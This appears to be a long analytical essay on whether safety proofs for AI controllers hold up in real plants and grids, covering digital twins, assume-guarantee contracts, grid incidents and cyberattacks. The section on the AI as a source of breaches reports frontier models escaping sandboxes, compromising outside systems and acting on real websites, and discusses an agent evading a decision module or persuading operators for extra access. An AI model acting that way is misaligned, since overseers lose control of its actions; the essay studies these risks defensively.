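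Monitors can also detect a problem too late. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that a monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the equipment, but can detect a false model only from its physical effects. In the tank, an unexpected inflow of 0.1 m a minute would raise the level to at most 9.9 m by the next check, when the monitor could stop the pump and open the drain. A hidden pipe adding 0.4 m a minute could make the tank overflow before that check. The tank therefore needs enough spare room for whatever goes wrong between checks, and deciding how much is enough requires a further assumption.

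The workshop participant who called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" considers monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if advocates really believed they had a guarantee. This criticism seems too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and monitoring is meant to detect signs that it isn't.

### When the plant changes

Mertens and Denil (2025) observe in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* that physical systems, unlike software, keep changing after installation through maintenance, wear and user error. While the system is running, they check the twin with measures that engineers normally use to validate a model during design, such as the average and largest relative error. If the twin and the physical system diverge, they re-estimate the twin's parameters from past data. Their test case is a gantry crane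 of the kind used in ports.

Operators can't freely experiment on a running plant, so they can compare the twin with the plant only under conditions that arise in normal use. The twin therefore gets the least checking for emergencies, when the proof matters most. Undocumented changes can stay hidden for the same reason. If a technician fits a stronger pump and doesn't record it, the twin is immediately wrong, but the measurements may look normal until the AI first runs the pump at full power.

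In the brake study, engineers doubled the gain of the pressure controller, which determines how strongly it reacts to an error. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the test, pressure then built up faster than the old model allowed. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues widened the model's ranges to enclose the new recording, which nearly tripled the allowance for error in the torque. Their single recording from after the change was enough to repair the fit but not to support a useful guarantee. When no new data exists yet, they recommend widening the ranges by engineering judgement, which they acknowledge carries no statistical guarantee.

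The National Academies warn that changes in a plant or its twin may require engineers to repeat the verification. A safety proof still applies if the updated model allows only behaviour that the old model also allowed. Otherwise, the verifier has to run again before the AI continues. Engineers can do some of this work in advance by proving safety for a range of values. The tank proof holds for any maximum inflow below 0.5 m a minute, so an update from 0.3 to 0.35 needs no new proof, but an update to 0.6 should stop the pump.

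A twin that updates itself can also hide a slow decline. Suppose silt builds up in the tank's drain, which removes 0.01 m a minute less each week. The twin updates its drain rate every week, so its predictions stay accurate, and a monitor that compares those predictions with the plant never raises an alarm. After 20 weeks the drain removes only 0.3 m a minute, no more than the pump adds. The monitor therefore has to compare the plant with the fixed limits in the certificate as well as with the latest twin. All of this assumes that nobody has forged the measurements.

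### Do proofs reach the physical world?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines in the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its software would not make the software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a defective transistor. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. He concludes that we can expect, at most, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

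Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that allows any temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature stays below 50, even though it gives no precise value. Such a model also does not need complete data about the starting state, a requirement that Dickson regards as another obstacle.

Ammann's example of a useful abstraction is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody certified how far the springs differ from real rubber. Like the Purdue twin, the simulation predicts well but has no proven bound on its error, which matters little in table tennis because a mistake only loses a point.

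Ammann is right in principle, but somebody still has to establish that the temperature cannot reach 50 degrees. This is where engineering the facility makes the most difference. Nobody can limit the wind on Mars. In a cooling plant or a factory, engineers can choose a heater that is too weak to reach the limit, remove other sources of heat and test the equipment before the AI starts. They often deal with poorly understood effects in this way already, by oversizing equipment until the effects no longer matter. (Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove synthetic DNA harmless, but that harm would occur outside the facility.)

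Engineering also avoids part of the sampling problem. If a safety cut-out works in 3,000 independent tests, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most about once in 1,000 uses. Two cut-outs that each fail at that rate would both fail only once in a million uses, if their failures are independent. It would take about three million trials to establish that figure by testing the pair together. The independence has to come from the design, for example from separate sensors and power supplies, and the power plants that disconnected in Spain lacked it.

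## Can proofs about separate facilities be combined?

A proof about one facility usually depends on assumptions about other facilities. The proof for a cooling plant assumes a working electricity supply, and the proof for a grid assumes something about how its customers draw power. A single proof covering all of them would not need these assumptions, but it would be far too large for today's verifiers, and the companies might refuse to share their models. Engineers therefore try to prove things about each facility separately and then combine the results.

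### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component must do when its surroundings meet stated conditions. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) develops a general theory of such contracts. The theory is meant to let suppliers work independently, so that if each part satisfies its own contract, the assembled system satisfies the contract for the whole.

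Formally, a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of how every relevant quantity changes over time. A contains the behaviours in which the surroundings meet the conditions, and G contains those in which the component does what the contract guarantees. A component satisfies the contract if all of its behaviours in A are also in G, so its behaviours outside A are unrestricted. Theorists usually add all the behaviours outside A to G, which simplifies the other definitions without changing which components satisfy the contract.

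*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) gives the standard definitions of refinement and composition. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G, meaning its assumptions are no stricter and its guarantees are no weaker. Suppose a data centre's operator has promised to change its load by at most 50 MW a minute while grid frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. A new AI controller that limits changes to 40 MW a minute while frequency stays between 49 and 51 Hz satisfies a contract that refines the original, so the operator can install it without anyone repeating the proof for the grid.

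The composition of (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) is the contract (A, G) with

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (all behaviours outside G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined system must meet both components' guarantees. Its surroundings must make both components' assumptions true, but only for behaviours in which both guarantees hold, because each component may supply some of what the other needs.

A proof of the whole then takes three steps:

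1. Prove that the first component satisfies its contract.
2. Prove that the second component satisfies its contract.
3. Prove that the composition of the two contracts refines the contract for the whole system.

The third step involves only the contracts, so the person doing it doesn't need to know anything about the AI or the machinery in either facility. This step is easy when only one facility makes assumptions about the other, such as a cooling plant that relies on a power station, but harder when each relies on the other.

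### Ten data centres and a grid

Suppose ten data centres each have the 50 MW contract. The grid operator promises to keep frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz as long as total load changes by at most 500 MW a minute. If other customers' demand is steady, the data centres together cannot exceed that limit, since 10 × 50 = 500.

But the argument looks circular. The frequency stays in its band because the loads change slowly, and the loads change slowly because the frequency stays in its band. Suppose the frequency drops to 49 Hz at the same moment that all ten data centres disconnect, and the power goes out. No one has broken a contract, because the data centres only promised to change their loads slowly while the frequency was in its band, and the grid operator only promised to keep it there while the loads changed slowly.

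Kanno and colleagues prove that contracts like these guarantee the whole system exactly when two conditions hold. Each component's guarantee must be strong enough for every neighbour that relies on it, and there must be no loop of components in which each relies on something the next could violate. The grid and the data centres form such a loop.

Induction over time removes the circularity if each promise covers a slightly longer period than the assumptions behind it. Suppose each data centre sets its load for each second according to the frequency it measured up to the end of the previous second, and that everything has stayed within limits up to the end of second t.

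- Each data centre has measured only acceptable frequencies, so it keeps to its 50 MW limit during second t + 1. Together the loads keep to 500 MW.
- The loads have therefore kept to their limit through second t + 1, so the grid operator keeps the frequency in its band during that second too.

Everything is then within limits up to the end of second t + 1, and the same argument applies to each second after that, so a system that starts within its limits stays within them. No part of the system can be the first to violate its guarantee. The simultaneous collapse is impossible because a data centre can respond to a bad frequency only after it has occurred.

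The delay has to exist in the real equipment. Kanno and colleagues also note that engineers can build controllers with this property for some kinds of specification, but say they know of no method that works for every kind.

Engineers can also break the loop by making it impossible for a neighbour to violate one of the assumptions. For example, each data centre could draw its power through a battery system that cannot change its demand on the grid by more than 50 MW a minute at any frequency. The grid operator would then no longer have to rely on the data centres to limit those changes themselves. A third option is to treat the grid and the data centres as one component, with a single, larger proof. This may permit better performance, because separate components have to treat each other's behaviour as an unknown disturbance and leave room for the worst case.

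### The eleventh data centre

Now an eleventh data centre connects, with the same contract and an equally good proof. If all eleven raise their load at the full permitted rate, the total changes by 550 MW a minute. Every data centre has complied with its contract, but the grid operator's assumption is false, so the frequency may leave its band. If it does, the contracts no longer bind the data centres, which may disconnect and make the imbalance worse.

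The mistake is in the third step of the proof, which was completed for ten data centres but not repeated for eleven. Inspecting any one facility would not reveal it. Benveniste and colleagues list missing information about interference through shared resources as one of the recurring causes of failure between suppliers, and the 500 MW allowance is one such resource.

The total could easily be corrected by limiting each data centre to 45 MW a minute, or 495 MW a minute for all eleven. But ten operators would then have to accept a tighter limit because of a newcomer, and someone would need the authority to impose it. The problem may also go unnoticed for years, because eleven facilities rarely all increase their load at once. They would do so more often if their AI controllers responded to the same electricity price.

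### Combining certificates

Many controllers come with a certificate instead of a simple limit such as 50 MW a minute. One common kind is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the system's normal state and positive everywhere else. If the number always falls when nothing disturbs the system, the system returns to normal. Engineers can use the system's equations to check that the number falls, without having to solve them.

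*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which ARIA funded, proves a rule for combining Lyapunov functions. Each component needs its own function and a limit on how strongly its inputs can increase that function. Engineers then certify the wiring between components by showing that each component's inputs stay within what its certificate assumes. The whole system then also has a certificate, if enough "slack" remains.

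Two cooling plants that share a supply of cold water illustrate the condition. Let V₁ and V₂ measure how far each plant is from its normal state. Each plant recovers on its own, but a disturbance in one also warms the other's water. Suppose that, with time in hours,

dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + kV₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + kV₁.

Adding the two gives

d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ −(1 − k)(V₁ + V₂).

If k is 0.4, the total disturbance falls by at least 45% an hour. If k is 1.2, the certificate fails, and in the worst case the disturbance grows by 22% an hour, even though each plant is stable when tested alone. In Capucci and Myers's terms, the connection uses up slack k, which must be less than 1. Slacks add up as engineers connect more components, so a connection that was harmless in a small network may push the total over the limit in a larger one.

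Capucci and Myers's rule for ordinary safety limits also covers loops, because they define a component so that its output depends only on its present state and its input affects only its next state. This builds in the one-step delay that the data centres needed. A second rule lets engineers certify a simplified model and apply the result to the detailed system, if every step of the detailed system corresponds to a step of the simplified one. Capucci and Myers concentrate on the algebra and leave practical tools to future work.

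Guarantees that hold only with some probability also weaken when engineers combine them. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) tried to train a neural network to cross a simulated floor of nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed its movements. They could not verify any guarantee for a single controller making the whole journey, so they split it into stages and trained a controller and a certificate for each. The best verified route used three controllers, with guaranteed success probabilities of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a guarantee of only about 33% for the whole journey.

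Multiplying the guarantees for separate parts makes the combined guarantee much weaker, so Žikelić and colleagues also derived a tighter bound for each part. The system would need many small steps to reach an unsafe state, and the certificate's value falls on average at every step, so reaching one is less likely than the older formula implied. With typical values for the nine rooms, a certificate that guaranteed 99% under the older formula guarantees 99.87% under the new one.

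The three controllers work one after another, each starting where the last finished. Facilities on a grid run at the same time and disturb each other, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Engineers can instead add up each facility's chance of failure, as they can for the error bounds of a digital twin. The chance that any facility is the first to break its contract is at most that sum, even if the failures are related.

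### Texas, February 2021

The gas and electricity systems in Texas depended on each other much as the grid and the data centres do. Gas-fired power stations needed fuel, and many of the wells, compressors and processing plants that supplied it needed electricity. In normal conditions this loop was harmless, because each system received enough from the other to keep supplying it.

In February 2021 a severe freeze disabled power stations and gas equipment across the state. To prevent a total collapse, the grid operator ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million people lost electricity. Some of the cuts disconnected gas equipment, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. In a joint inquiry, the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability organisation NERC found that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed had never been identified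 as critical customers whose power supply should be protected.

This coupling is dangerous because cutting demand can create a new shortage. Suppose supply is 1,000 MW short, and every 100 MW of demand the operator cuts also removes 20 MW of generation by stopping the gas supply to power plants. Cutting 1,000 MW leaves a new shortage of 200 MW, cutting that leaves 40 MW, and so on, so the operator has to cut 1,000/(1 − 0.2) = 1,250 MW in total. Cuts can end the shortage only if they remove less generation than demand, which is the same condition as k < 1 for the cooling plants.

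Contracts could have exposed the problem in advance. A gas company's contract would have listed electricity among its assumptions, and the emergency plan for cutting off customers would have contradicted that assumption. Engineers could then have protected the circuits that supplied the gas company.

That would have helped, but probably not enough to prevent the crisis. The inquiry attributed about twice as much of the lost gas production to freezing and weather as to loss of power. Cold was a common cause of failure. It disabled many facilities at once without any of them affecting another. Such failures are not independent, so engineers can't multiply their probabilities as they could for two separate safety cut-outs.

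Composition keeps track of a common cause of failure if the contracts mention it. If every power station's contract guarantees operation only above −10 °C, that temperature becomes an assumption of the whole system, and people can check it against weather records. Composition doesn't reveal causes that the contracts omit, which could include an AI model or software update shared by many facilities, even if the facilities have no physical connection.

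### Virginia, July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid without warning. NERC's *Incident Review* traces this to a failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line. Protection equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, in case the fault had cleared, and the voltage in the area dipped each time an attempt failed. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for between 42 and 66 milliseconds each time.

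Some of the data centres had controls that counted voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute switched the facility to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours. The line protection and the data centres' controls had all worked as designed.

Frequency rose by less than 0.05 Hz, a tenth of what the contract in the earlier example allows. That contract would have required the data centres to keep their load nearly constant, but they dropped it at once. Because the contract leaves out voltage, no proof could have shown that these data centres satisfied the contract.

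An accurate version would also assume that voltage dips no more than twice in any minute. The grid operator would then have had to guarantee this, and the settings for reconnecting the line would have shown that it couldn't. Engineers could have found the conflict on paper and made the equipment wait longer between attempts to reconnect. NERC now advises operators to consider such loads when they choose these settings. But finding the conflict required knowing that the dip counters existed, and NERC learned about them from the data centres' owners after the event.

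The list of interactions was still incomplete two years later. According to PJM, which operates the regional grid, a mechanical failure on another 230 kV line on 22 July 2026 caused data centres drawing 2,970 MW to disconnect. The loss of load raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect. (These figures are preliminary, and PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW.) A contract that dealt only with voltage dips would not cover this interaction between the two groups. The Spanish cascade spread in the same way, but through power stations.

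The second wave was a little over a third the size of the first, and the cascade ended there. It would have continued if each wave had been larger than the one before. Neither event caused a blackout, and in 2026 the operators rebalanced generation and demand within nine minutes.

### Who is responsible for the whole?

Benveniste and colleagues see contracts as a way to assign each responsibility to a particular party. In Virginia, nobody had formally made the data centres responsible for grid stability. Their owners had designed them to protect the computers inside, and the backup supplies did so. Power Magazine points out that the trouble such an event causes on the grid doesn't appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log.

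After the 2024 event, NERC listed open questions, including whether large loads should come under its registration system and what counts as a large load. A similar disconnection of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. When the third and largest event happened in July 2026, NERC's reliability standards still did not apply to data centres.

Six days before that event, FERC had ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. According to PJM, these will not cover the voltage and frequency disturbances that data centres must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC is expected to add those requirements in 2027. Until then, a grid operator whose proof relies on data centres staying connected through such disturbances has to get that commitment from each one separately, ideally before the facility connects to the grid.

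## Can the boundary hold against attackers and against the AI itself?

The data centres in Virginia disturbed the grid by accident, but an intruder can choose which assumption to break, and when. The proofs for grids, cooling plants and tanks all assume that commands reach the equipment only through the approved controller and that the measurements come from the real plant. An intruder inside the control network can break both assumptions at once. Failure statistics are little help against this, because a person with the password to two independent safety cut-outs can disable them together, even though they would rarely fail together by chance.

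### Layers and gaps

Engineers usually describe an industrial control system as a stack of layers. The sensors, valves and motors are at the bottom. The programmable logic controllers are above them, followed by a supervisory system (often called SCADA) where operators monitor the whole process and change its settings. The servers that schedule production and store records come next, then the company's office network and finally the internet. Firewalls between the layers should pass only the traffic that the lower layer needs. The safety controller is separate from the stack.

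An air gap, meaning no network connection between a control system and the outside, would provide much of the informational closure that a proof needs, but few plants have a complete one. Suppliers' technicians bring in laptops to update machines, and staff carry files across on memory sticks. Manufacturers want remote access to diagnose faults without sending anyone. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, notes that the substations connecting wind and solar farms to the grid are typically unmanned, so grid companies supervise them remotely. In power grids, water systems and air traffic control, connections that once ran on dedicated wires now use the internet, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

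A frontier model makes an air gap harder to keep, because it normally runs in its developer's data centre. Google's cooling AI ran in the cloud too, so the plant needed a permanent connection to it. An operator who wants both AI control and an air gap has to install the controller on site, which is much easier if the controller is small.

### Networks that people thought were closed

The best-known attack on an isolated network is Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged perhaps 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The control network there had no internet connection, but the program got in with the people and equipment that moved in and out as part of normal work. While it damaged the machines, the operators' screens showed normal readings.

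In 2017, the Triton attack reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were assumed to be out of an intruder's reach. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the tampering caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice in response. Nobody was hurt. If the intruders had avoided causing the fault, the plant could have kept running without reliable protection against explosions and toxic leaks. Triton is the most worrying of these cases for a closed domain, because guarantees like the one for the factory robot and its light beam depend on the safety controller.

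Ukraine's grid companies assumed that only their own staff could operate their switches remotely. In December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three companies for several hours. A year later, an attack on one transmission substation blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2015, crews restored power by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. A company that had replaced those crews with automation would have taken longer to recover.

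The Polish attacks came on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. CERT Polska describes them as purely destructive. The attackers damaged the devices that grid companies used to supervise at least 30 wind and solar farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. At a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program designed to destroy the plant's data. At a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The staff responded quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

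The failed assumption at the smaller plant concerned a private mobile network, separate from the internet, that a grid company used to communicate with equipment at many sites. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* confirms that the plant's device on this network had not been exposed to the internet, so an audit that checked only for internet exposure would have passed it. But any device on the private network could contact any other, so the plant's security depended on every other site. The grid company had a rule for how operating data should enter and leave a substation, but none for the separate channel used to administer the communications equipment. This violated effect exclusivity, the premise in Moon and Varshney's theorem that everything passes through the one interface in the model.

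CERT Polska found this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It recommends that plants treat any network whose configuration they can't check as no more trustworthy than the internet. A proof should likewise assume that the private network is closed only if the plant's own engineers can verify this or enforce it at their end of the connection.

The investigation took more than three months. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so the staff first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. The staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30 in the morning, but the intruder remained active in the network until after 10. Reinstalling a certified controller therefore doesn't restore its guarantee until somebody has also blocked the route the intruder used to get in.

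An attack can also make many separate facilities fail together. CERT Polska reports that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. An N-1 check covers the loss of one wind farm, but the attackers reached at least 30 on the same day. Analysts calculated that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped generating, but that depended on the size of the farms, and the N-1 rule does not ensure it.

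### When the measurements are false

The proof shows that the water level in the tank never exceeds 9.8 m if the drain opens whenever the level reaches 9.5 m. The installed drain responds to the gauge reading, which makes no difference as long as the gauge is accurate. If somebody makes the gauge always report 5 m, the controller leaves the drain shut, a decision module approves more pumping, and the tank overflows, even though every program behaves as its designers proved it would at a water level of 5 m.

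Verifying a neural controller for every possible reading prevents an attacker from finding an unusual input that makes the network issue a forbidden command. But an attacker can still use false readings to obtain a permitted command that is wrong for the system's real state. For example, pumping at 0.3 m a minute is always within the AI's allowed range, but it is dangerous only at some water levels.

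A runtime monitor can detect crude forgeries, such as a reading that stays at 5 m while the pump is running, because they contradict the world model. But the monitor has to tolerate small differences, or ripples on the water would set it off. Suppose it accepts a difference of up to 0.02 m a minute between the predicted and reported change in level. An attacker can then make the reported level fall behind the real one by 0.02 m every minute without raising an alarm, and after ten minutes the gauge reads 0.2 m low. The drain may now stay shut until the real level is 9.7 m, and the water can rise another 0.3 m, to the rim, before the next check. A worn gauge could drift in the same way, but an attacker can choose the direction and the timing.

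More gauges help if they are independent. With three, the controller can use the middle reading, which stays within the range of the two true readings even if the third is false. In general, 2f + 1 gauges can tolerate f false ones, because at least one true reading is at or above the middle value and at least one is at or below it. This depends only on the number of false gauges, so it holds for sabotage as well as for accidents. It fails if all the gauges send their readings through the same compromised computer.

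### Defences that software cannot undo

A float switch can protect the tank even from an intruder who controls the gauge, the network and the AI. Engineers mount it at 9.85 m and wire it directly to the pump's power supply. In normal operation the level peaks at 9.8 m, so the switch does nothing. If false gauge readings let the water rise to the switch, the switch cuts the power. Even if this takes ten seconds, the level rises by only another 0.05 m, to 9.9 m. An overflow pipe is simpler because it needs no electricity. Like the undersized heater in the cooling plant, both set a limit that holds for every command and every reading, but someone still has to check that the switch moves freely and the pipe is clear.

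Many safety controllers have a physical key switch that prevents anyone from changing the program until a person turns the key. This protects the controller from remote reprogramming as long as staff turn the key back after maintenance.

One-way data links protect the plant's network. In a typical design, the plant's side has a light source and the outside has a detector, with no hardware for sending data back. Engineers elsewhere can then watch the plant's measurements, and an AI outside can keep a digital twin up to date or advise on next week's schedule, but neither can send a command. The controller therefore has to be inside, and its updates must arrive another way, often on a technician's laptop. Where traffic must flow both ways, CERT Polska recommends allowing only listed connections and monitoring for unexpected traffic. ARIA's proposed firewall, whose software would come with a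 proof of correctness, would strengthen this kind of barrier.

Intruders can also exploit the safeguards. If a gatekeeper stops the plant whenever something looks wrong, an attacker can stop the plant by making something look wrong. Shutting down was the safe outcome for the petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but shutting down a heating plant in a snowstorm does most of the harm that an attacker could hope to cause. Heating plants therefore need a fallback that keeps the heat on at reduced output, preferably using simple local controls with no network connection.

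### The AI as a source of breaches

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI developers, both disclosed in 2026 that their models had acted outside intended limits. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, with minimal effect.

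The July tests were unusual. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their hacking ability, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A plant operator would have no reason to run an AI that way. But the tests show that a current model can find a way through a boundary that a well-funded company built to contain it.

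According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, monitors everything they do in research, and requires a safety review before staff, and later the public, can use them. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out, so that engineers can find weaknesses first. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). It also runs a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

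OpenAI's first upgrades after July proved insufficient, and in September a model in training gained limited access to the internet (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers, independent of each other.

Misconfiguration played a large part in these cases, as it did in Poland. Anthropic reviewed records of recent evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox, the restricted environment where it runs, to reach outside systems that should have been off limits. It did find several sandboxes that people had set up wrongly, and models had used the mistakes. Proving the sandbox software correct would not have prevented this. Somebody has to compare the actual connections with the permitted ones, and do so again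 whenever anything changes.

These responses would also be too slow for a plant. In the September incident, 日本時事新聞 reports, monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job still ran for about two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the Iberian grid collapsed in slightly less time than that after the Granada disconnection. Stopping the AI also doesn't necessarily stop the equipment, since a pump may keep running at its last setting. A facility therefore needs a local backup controller even if its AI has a good off switch.

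### A narrow controller or a general agent

A narrow verified controller avoids most of this problem. For example, a small neural network might turn ten sensor readings into one temperature setting between 18 and 26 °C. The software that runs it only reads those ten numbers and writes the setting, so the network can't write a program, look for a password or send a message. Dalrymple's plan to run the plant with only a pruned or much smaller copy of the frontier model therefore improves security as well as making verification easier.

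The narrow controller doesn't protect the plant from outside attackers. None of the attacks on Natanz, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine or Poland needed an AI inside the plant, and verifying the controller doesn't stop an intruder who can replace its software or falsify its measurements. A narrow controller does let the engineers concentrate on keeping people out, because they don't also have to contain a capable AI inside.

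A general agent behind a decision module is riskier than the theorems suggest. They assume that the AI has no way round the module, but a general agent that is good at hacking is the component most likely to find one. As models become more capable, the theorems remain true but this assumption becomes less plausible. The agent might also get round the module through the operators. Unlike a controller that only outputs a temperature, an agent that writes reports and recommendations might persuade an operator to grant it extra access for what looks like a good reason.

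OpenAI seems to accept that it can't yet offer a strong guarantee for a general model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases, structured arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. It warns that matching the rigour of those industries is difficult because each level of capability brings new complexity. A small cooling controller doesn't have this difficulty, since its abilities stay the same until somebody replaces it.

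OpenAI also relies on isolation mainly during research. Once staff start using a model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI then depends more on monitoring and on alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend). A closed domain would have to keep its boundary in place during everyday use, when staff have the most reasons to open it.

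The safest arrangement is probably to keep the general agent away from the plant. It can design the controller and search for a certificate on computers with no connection to the facility, and people can carry the result across after the checker accepts it. Developers still have to isolate the agent, because it works with a detailed model of the plant's limits and backup systems, which would be useful to an attacker. Intruders at the larger Polish heat and power plant had stolen sensitive information about the company's operations before anyone tried to destroy its data.

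## What happens when the products of a closed system leave it?

Even a plant with a perfect boundary has to release its products. Power stations send out electricity, laboratories send out molecules, factories send out parts, and AI systems send out prices and recommendations. A proof that a reaction vessel stays below 80 °C doesn't cover what its contents do after they leave the building.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Engineers can easily meet this requirement if the specification mentions only conditions inside the system, such as temperatures and clearances, but then the guarantee covers only the inside of the system. If the specification forbids harm to anyone anywhere, the model has to describe everywhere the product might go, and the domain is no longer closed.

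Chlorofluorocarbons show how a product can be safe where it is made and used but cause harm elsewhere. Chemists developed them around 1930 as refrigerants that didn't burn and were barely toxic, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide then in use. A proof that the factory was safe could have been correct, and so could a proof about a kitchen with a leaking refrigerator. But neither would have covered the stratosphere, which nobody thought to consider for more than forty years. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would rise there and destroy ozone.

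### From electricity to advice

Outputs differ in how well engineers can bound their later effects. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Output | What engineers can check before it leaves | What depends on the world outside |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Voltage, frequency, line flows | How customers respond to prices |
| Standard parts | Dimensions, strength, material | Use in a machine they don't suit |
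| New materials | Properties that somebody has thought to measure | Ageing, breakdown products, untested effects |
| Biological sequences | Whether the sequence resembles a listed hazard | What it does in a living thing, and whether it spreads |
| Software | Whether it meets its own specification | How it interacts with other people's programs |
| Advice to people | Length, format, sometimes correctness | What people do with it |

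Electricity is at the top even though people can use it to do harm. A megawatt-hour from an AI dispatcher is the same as one from a human dispatcher, so the AI's choices have little influence on what customers do with it. A specification like Dalrymple's counts only harm that would not have happened otherwise, so it excludes nearly all of the downstream harm. Prices are the exception, because many data centres may respond to the same price at once.

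A standard part comes with something like an assume-guarantee contract. A bolt's manufacturer promises that it will hold a certain load within a certain temperature range, and the buyer has to stay within those limits. This works because engineers have used bolts for a long time and know which conditions matter. Nobody could have written such a contract for the first chlorofluorocarbon, because nobody knew then that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer.

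A laboratory can limit the damage from a chemical by making only a little of it, but that doesn't work for a biological sequence that can make copies of itself.

A proof about a piece of software can be correct but leave out the other systems the software affects. A program that provably does what its designers wanted may still send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover every server the program might ever contact.

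### Should a DNA synthesizer demand a proof?

The most detailed argument about downstream effects concerns machines that build DNA to order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes putting secure hardware in each synthesizer that would refuse to run without a machine-checkable proof of safety. Design software would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Drones and the chips that run AI would also need proofs, so a terrorist group planning to release a virus would be stopped at several stages.

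They compare their system to drug approval, where a company must prove to a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it. But this comparison weakens their argument, because companies prove safety by giving the drug to people in clinical trials. The trials are necessary because nobody can derive all of a drug's effects from a description of the molecule.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what all the genetic material in the human body does, and a proof would also need quantum chemistry far more advanced than today's. Someone would still have to show that the world model matches reality, so Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

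Andrew Dickson reaches a similar conclusion by looking at simulations. He argues that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect people requires simulating it in a complete human body for years. The leading simulation he found, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells and a year has about 26,000 20-minute periods, so simulating a body for one year would take around 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple.

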